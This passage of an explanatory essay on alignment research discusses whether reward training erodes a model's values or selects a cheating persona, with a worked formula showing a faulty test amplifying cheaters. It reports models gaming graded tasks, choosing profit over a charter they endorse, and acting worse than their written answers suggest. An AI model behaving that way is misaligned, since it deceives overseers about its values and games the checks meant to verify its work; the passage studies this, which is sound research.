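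The effect of reading was fragile, however. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 example decisions, or 2 per cent, to favour profit over the charter, the charter model's compliance fell from 90 to 13 per cent. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as much as before. *Alignment Pretraining* similarly reports that reading about well-behaved AI didn't protect models against emergent misalignment.

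### Worn away or selected

Reward might gradually weaken the restraint a model has learned from people. Another possibility is that human text already contains honest workers, cheats and flatterers, and reward determines which of them the model plays. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a version of the second explanation, the persona selection model proposed by Marks and colleagues. On this view, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and later training draws out and refines one of them as the assistant.

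Selection can be drastic even when the unwanted character is rare. Suppose that reward training weighs whole characters as Diplodocus weighed moves, with a penalty β for departing from the original mixture. If character k starts with a share w_k and earns an average reward R_k, its new share is proportional to

w_k × exp(R_k / β)

Suppose 1 per cent of the characters are cheats, and a faulty test passes 90 per cent of their answers but only 50 per cent of honest characters' answers. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of a cheat by e⁸, or about 3,000, which raises the cheats' share from 1 per cent to about 97 per cent. If the test were sound and passed both groups equally often, the share would stay at 1 per cent.

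This account explains emergent misalignment well. In human writing, someone who cheats is more likely to lie and steal too, so rewarding a model for cheating could also make it more likely to lie and steal. The account also fits a technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly provide a context for the bad behaviour during training. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that this can keep the behaviour from spreading. The account can explain this because someone who cheats with permission is a different sort of character from someone who cheats without it. If training simply wore away the model's values, the effect shouldn't depend on the instructions.

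Neither account easily explains why Hacker-Opus behaved well when nobody was grading it. If training had worn away its values or given it a thoroughly dishonest character, the effects should have shown everywhere. Instead, it seems to have learned from reward a way of acting in graded tasks, while much of its ordinary behaviour stayed intact. The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its attacks looks similar. If so, models' answers to written questions could continue to show values improving with capability while their conduct on long tasks got worse.

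One result from Baines and colleagues is a problem for pure selection. They replaced the example decisions with reinforcement learning on tasks where following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. The formula predicts no change, because both characters earn the same reward. But when the models answered without reasoning first, those that had read the charter were only 8 points more likely to follow it than those that hadn't, and all of them slightly favoured profit. Models that could reason first lost only a little of what they had gained from reading, although they sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing profit. Finding the cheapest ship may be easier to learn than applying seven rules, in which case reward training would favour the simpler motive even when the better one earned just as much.
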